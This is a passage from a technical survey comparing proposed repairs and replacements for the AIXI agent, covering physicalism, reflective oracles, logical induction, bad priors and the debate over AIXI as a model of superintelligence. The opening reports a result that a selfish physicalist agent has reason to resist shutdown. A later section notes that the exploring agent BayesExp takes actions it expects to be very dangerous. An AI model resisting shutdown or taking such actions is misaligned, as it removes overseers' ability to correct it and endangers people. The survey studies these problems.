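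For example, suppose an agent cares only about its own experiences of a red room and a green room. Having neither experience must be the worst outcome and having both the best, even if the agent hates green. For any selfish agent of this kind, death is the worst outcome and an extra copy of itself is never bad, so it also has a reason to resist shutdown. Critics objected that people can easily imagine fates worse than death, and Kosoy has called this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. One possible answer is that humans are not perfect physicalists. Another is that an agent can never be sure that death is the end. Kosoy was not comfortable with any of the available answers.

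*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the requirement with a new bridge transform that lets an agent conclude that a program is not running. But more information can now add possibilities that a vaguer hypothesis had ruled out. For example, an agent that knows nothing about how computation and physics are related confidently concludes that they are unconnected. If it then learns a program's output, it concludes that the universe runs that program. The old transform did not have this problem, and total ignorance seems a poor basis for a confident belief.

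The formalism is also hard to learn. Researchers trying to understand physicalism have complained that they faced a lot of difficult mathematics before they had any simple examples. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* supplies some worked examples, but describes the framework as "somewhat tentative". More importantly, nobody has proved a regret bound for a physicalist agent, or settled what regret should mean for one. So far, the guarantees that make infra-Bayesianism attractive apply only to agents with a boundary between themselves and their environment.

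## Which failures each proposal fixes

No proposal repairs all four of AIXI's failures. The agents that include themselves among their hypotheses need an oracle, so their computation is still unlimited. The approaches that limit computation mostly keep the boundary between agent and world. In the table, "solved" means a definition or theorem removes the failure, even if it requires an oracle. "Partly" means the repair covers only some cases or lacks a useful guarantee.

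| Proposal | Agent missing from its hypotheses | Fixed boundary | Free computation | Dependence on the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint AIXI | untouched: its own policy may be incomputable | partly: predicts its actions, but plans as if it controlled them all | untouched | untouched |
| Hardened AIXI | untouched | partly: learns about tampering with its outgoing actions | untouched | untouched |
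| Reflective AIXI | solved, if all agents share an oracle | untouched: treats its future actions as free choices | untouched: the oracle replaces reasoning | untouched, unless it uses Thompson sampling |
| Self-reflective AIXI, and agents with a reflective universal inductor | solved, if all agents share an oracle | partly: can learn from their own accidents, but may distrust themselves | untouched | untouched: their own actions can count as bad news |
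| Space-time embedded intelligence | partly: the agent needs no hypotheses, but its designers choose from outside | solved: the world runs the agent and can overwrite it | partly: slow programs score lower, but nobody can find the best one | untouched: the best program depends on the assumed laws |
| Logical induction | partly: accurate about its own prices, but takes no actions | untouched | partly: computable, with no useful time limit | partly: the order of the traders stops mattering in the long run |
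| Boundedly rational inductive agents | partly: hypotheses need not describe the agent | untouched | partly: nearly as fast as their hypotheses | partly: they test any hypothesis that keeps promising more |
| Infra-Bayesian learners | partly: one true incomplete model is enough | untouched | partly: fast in one narrow case | partly: guarantees hold for every true model, if mistakes are reversible |
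| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | partly: hypotheses include the agent's program | partly: the agent is a program that the universe runs, but nothing guarantees learning | partly: can be uncertain what programs output | untouched: no regret bound |

### Closing the hypothesis class

A set is *closed* under an operation if applying the operation to its members always gives another member. The whole numbers are closed under addition but not under division. AIXI's hypotheses don't include AIXI itself, which is a failure of closure. The operation here is finding the best agent for a class of environments, and the best agent for the computable environments is not computable. A more powerful class has the same problem unless it contains its own best agents.

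Closure alone is easy to achieve. Wyeth and colleagues note that any Nash equilibrium provides a trivial example, in which each player's class of strategies contains only the one that the player uses in the equilibrium. Each player then correctly predicts the others' strategies with certainty and responds optimally, but nobody has learned anything. Reflective oracles count as a solution because their class is closed and also contains every computable strategy.

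Programs suit this purpose because they are easy to combine. A program with the oracle can call two others, mix their predictions and plan with the result, and the combination is still a program with the oracle. Wyeth is coming to believe that this is the main role of programs in the theory, and that they would be useful even to someone who doubted that the universe is computable.

Reflective oracles, the reflective universal inductor and logical inductors all depend on a fixed point. The first two are oracles, and their fixed points exist because they can answer at random in a tie.

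Logical inductors require traders' orders to vary continuously with prices, instead of relying on randomization. If a trader could buy one share at any price below 0.8 and sell one at any other price, no price would balance the market, because the trader would buy or sell at every price. With continuous orders, the trader would have to shift gradually from buying to selling as the price rose, so at some price it would trade nothing.

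So repairing AIXI and replacing it are less different than they look. Garrabrant and colleagues gave up AIXI's Bayesian mixture, but they handle self-reference with nearly the same mathematics as the researchers who kept it. Neither approach allows exact thresholds. A program with a reflective oracle cannot detect a tie, and a trader in logical induction cannot change its whole order at the moment the price crosses 0.8.

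### What a movable boundary costs

An agent that predicts its own actions can learn how the world interferes with them. Wyeth distinguishes two kinds of interference. In a noisy situation, another action has a small fixed chance of replacing the one the agent chose. In an out-of-control situation, the action taken does not depend on the agent's choice. Once self-reflective AIXI has learned to predict the interference, it takes the best action in noisy situations, allowing for the noise. In out-of-control situations, all choices are equally good.

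The drawback is the loss of self-trust, which the island swimmer also lacked. Wyeth's test for a theory of embedded agency is whether the agent comes to behave like AIXI when nothing actually interferes with it. Self-reflective AIXI has not been shown to pass, because the theorem meant to prove that it does is broken.

Practice might help. If an agent has often swum in shallow water, a prior that favours simple explanations would probably lead it to expect that it can swim in the open sea too. But no theorem establishes how much practice is enough, and some actions can't be practised.

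Definitions that let the world affect the agent in more ways generally come with fewer guarantees. Orseau and Ring's definition covers every kind of damage to the agent but guarantees almost nothing. Hardened AIXI provably learns, but it handles only one kind of tampering.

### Why stronger oracles do not help with limited computation

A reflective oracle lets an agent's hypothesis class include environments that contain agents like itself. But no oracle helps with the problem of limited computation, because an agent that can look up every answer has no need to reason. AIXI, for example, would have no reason to use a calculator, because its predictions already take account of every sum the calculator could do.

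Wyeth tried to reintroduce limits by having AIXI send a few bits of advice to a weaker reasoner, but concluded that AIXI's computing power left little of interest to study. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* makes a related point about players who reason in the style of "she thinks that I think". Such reasoning adds computation but no new observations. The added computation can bring an imperfect model closer to the ideal Bayesian prediction, but the paper's ideal agents make that prediction from the start, so further reasoning is redundant for them.

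The approaches that do limit computation are either still slow or narrow in scope. According to Wyeth, the leading proposals for assigning probabilities to unfinished computations can beat every method that runs in polynomial time, but they need exponential time. A method that takes $2^n$ steps needs about a thousand steps for a problem of size 10 and more than $10^{30}$ for one of size 100. Boundedly rational inductive agents and Kosoy and Pathak's bandit learner need far less computation, but they handle much narrower problems.

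### How a bad prior can control AIXI

Solomonoff induction still works with a badly chosen universal machine, because changing the machine changes the total loss by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such guarantee. Their main construction is the dogmatic prior, which trapped the two reflective agents in matching pennies.

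The construction starts from any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish, and adds an environment $\nu$ to AIXI's usual mixture $\xi$. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ produces percepts with the probabilities that $\xi$ gives them. After the first departure from $\pi$, it gives a reward of 0 forever. The rigged mixture is

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

$\nu$ and $\xi$ make identical predictions while the agent follows $\pi$, so no experience can shift weight from one to the other. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the agent starts and remains 99% sure that $\nu$ will punish any departure from $\pi$.

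Suppose the best possible future is worth 1. Departing from $\pi$ is then worth less than 0.01, even if $\xi$ predicts the maximum reward for it. If following $\pi$ is worth 0.02 under $\xi$, AIXI follows $\pi$, and it departs only when that value falls to about 0.01.

The rigged mixture still gives $\xi$ a weight of 1/200, so an agent that only made predictions would incur at most about eight extra bits of prediction loss over all time, but AIXI can lose 98% of the available reward forever. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and $\pi$ gets every third bit right. AIXI follows $\pi$, so it does worse than an agent that guesses at random. If AIXI cared only about the present step, it would predict well, because no later punishment could deter it.

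Their other construction, the *indifference prior*, applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps. If the agent has two actions, for example, the universal machine treats the first $m$ bits of every program as a mask and reverses the agent's action wherever the mask has a 1. All masks are equally likely, so both actions lead to the same mixture of outcomes. Every policy is then optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. This machine is contrived. It has no program shorter than $m$ bits, and the construction fails if the agent lives longer than $m$ steps.

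Contrived machines are easier to recognize than to rule out. One could require a machine to run the programs of some reference machine with only a few extra bits. But Leike and Hutter calculate that the dogmatic machine needs only seven when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. Somebody also still has to choose the reference machine. They also describe Markus Müller's attempt to identify natural machines by using the probability that one machine simulates another to find a stable distribution over machines, which failed because no such distribution exists.

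*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski et al., 2025) uses the environment itself as the reference machine. This gives the paper's measure of complexity a definite meaning, but an agent that does not yet know its environment cannot base a prior on that measure.

### What remains of AIXI's optimality

AIXI has the highest possible score on Legg's measure of intelligence if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. Leike and Hutter show that under a different prior, its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. There is also a prior under which doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can.

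Hutter had also proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This property does not depend on the prior, but Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has it. Suppose a rival does better than $\pi$ in some environment. Then the two policies act differently after some history. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s next action and 0 forever if it takes any other. The rival does worse than $\pi$ there, so $\pi$ is Pareto optimal.

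The result about dogmatic priors also applies to agents with a reflective oracle, because Leike and colleagues use it in their counterexample with reflective agents. Programs in the reflective class can call the oracle, so the construction should work even for foolish policies that call it. No published proof seems to address Pareto optimality in the reflective class specifically, but Leike proves the theorem for every class that contains all computable environments, and the reflective class is one of these.

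AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI, can fail more completely. It runs a program only if it has a proof that the program does not overstate its own value. Leike's *Gödel prior* uses a universal machine that searches for a contradiction in the Peano axioms before it produces any output, and searches longer at each step. If it found a contradiction, it would output an impossibly high value. It never will if the axioms are consistent, but the axioms cannot prove their own consistency, so AIXItl cannot verify any program and never acts.

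Extra exploration reduces dependence on the prior. One way to add it is Thompson sampling. Leike proves that a Thompson sampler's regret grows more slowly than time if the environment always lets the agent recover from its mistakes and the discounting meets mild conditions. Another way is to use Tor Lattimore's agent *BayesExp*, which explores whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold that slowly shrinks to zero. However, Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp has to take actions that it calculates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

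The replacements for AIXI also face this danger. Boundedly rational inductive agents and infra-Bayesian learners can use experience to correct a bad prior only where mistakes are reversible, so whether they drop the first anvil on themselves depends on their prior beliefs.

### The dispute over AIXI as a starting point

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant made an influential case against starting from AIXI. Their 2019 survey, *Embedded Agency*, uses AIXI as a foil, an agent that deals with its environment from outside. They argue that a Bayesian agent must be large enough to consider the various ways the world could be, and then learn by ruling some of them out. An embedded agent is smaller than its world, so it has to update its beliefs with limited resources and under logical uncertainty. They admit that this leaves a gap, because Bayesian updating is also the main explanation of how an agent's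 actions on Monday can avoid working against its actions on Tuesday. (Infra-Bayesian updating is one attempt to keep that consistency without a single prior.)

A forum critic answers that some of this is false of reflective AIXI, which updates by Bayes' rule in a world that contains its equals. In that sense reflective AIXI is already embedded, as researchers intended. On this view, "a theory of rationality for embedded agents" can mean a theory for agents as powerful as the ideal it describes, or one for agents of any power. Reflective AIXI provides only the first kind, which explains why reflective AIXI is well designed but can't be used to judge whether a particular robot is.

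Wyeth makes a similar distinction between unbounded embedded agency and *bounded rationality*, the problem of acting well with limited computation. Tampering with an agent's code and learning from one's own actions have little to do with computing power, so researchers can study both with unbounded agents. A full theory of bounded embedded agents would have to give something like an optimal program for every physical machine. He thinks this standard is very demanding, because such a theory would solve nearly every problem in designing a superintelligence except how to make it safe.

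He also sees a risk that his own approach, a theory of unbounded embedded agents, is a "theory of nothing", because every agent in a universe with limited computation has limited computation itself. The theory could be treated as describing the limit of ever more powerful agents, but that limit might depend on whether the agent's computing power grows faster than that of its surroundings.

The distinction settles the part of the dispute about the word "embedded", but not whether we can learn anything about bounded agents from results about unbounded ones.

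Wyeth, a researcher at AIXI Labs, an AI safety organization announced in 2026, provisionally holds that AIXI is the minimal model rich enough to capture the problems of getting a superintelligence to act as people intend. The standard theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake, so it leaves out traps, which are situations an agent can't recover from. AIXI's hypothesis class includes traps, and they are a large part of what makes a powerful agent dangerous to teach. AIXI Labs also expects long-horizon learning agents to converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful, though it acknowledges that this claim needs more rigour.

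*From AGI to ASI*, whose authors include Hutter, Wyeth and Orseau, goes further and describes Universal AI, the theory built around AIXI, as the theoretically well understood endpoint of machine intelligence. That seems generous, since AIXI can follow almost any policy depending on the prior. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is only a "relative theory".

A commenter on the announcement by AIXI Labs objects that AIXI solves the wrong problem. The commenter finds it plausible that one can define a sequence of agents that converges to something like AIXI, but sees little reason to expect the systems people actually train to do so. AIXI treats reward only as a quantity to maximize, while the people training a system use it to signal the behaviour they want. The commenter would rather model the problem as an *assistance game*, in which a machine tries to help a person and has to infer what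 the person wants. Developers currently combine broad pretraining with short episodes of reinforcement learning and a fairly secure reward channel. In the commenter's view, they settled on this method partly because it communicates what they want, which gives them a reason not to move towards AIXI.

AIXI Labs says it would study efficient algorithms with proven guarantees instead of AIXI if any existed for equally general environments. It doubts that anyone will find them, because practical AI succeeds by learning shortcuts for problems that are intractable in the worst case. A logical inductor with a useful time limit, or a regret bound for a physicalist agent, would therefore strengthen the case for replacing AIXI.

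The case for keeping AIXI would be stronger if agents slightly short of the ideal kept most of its advantages, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* does not settle whether they do. One test would be to give more computing time to two reflective agents whose approximate oracles have stopped at different stages. If the agents steadily became better at predicting each other, results about unbounded agents would be a useful guide to bounded ones. If their predictions stayed poor until the two oracles happened to agree, or if the outcome depended on which agent got the extra time first, Demski and Garrabrant would be right to start from bounded agents.

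The commenter on AIXI Labs would like to see a sequence of agents that starts with systems like today's. Each agent would be better at assistance games than the one before, until one became as insensitive as AIXI to what people are trying to tell it. A realistic sequence of this kind would show how a helpful system could turn into something like AIXI. Without one, AIXI's behaviour is weak evidence about the systems developers are likely to build.
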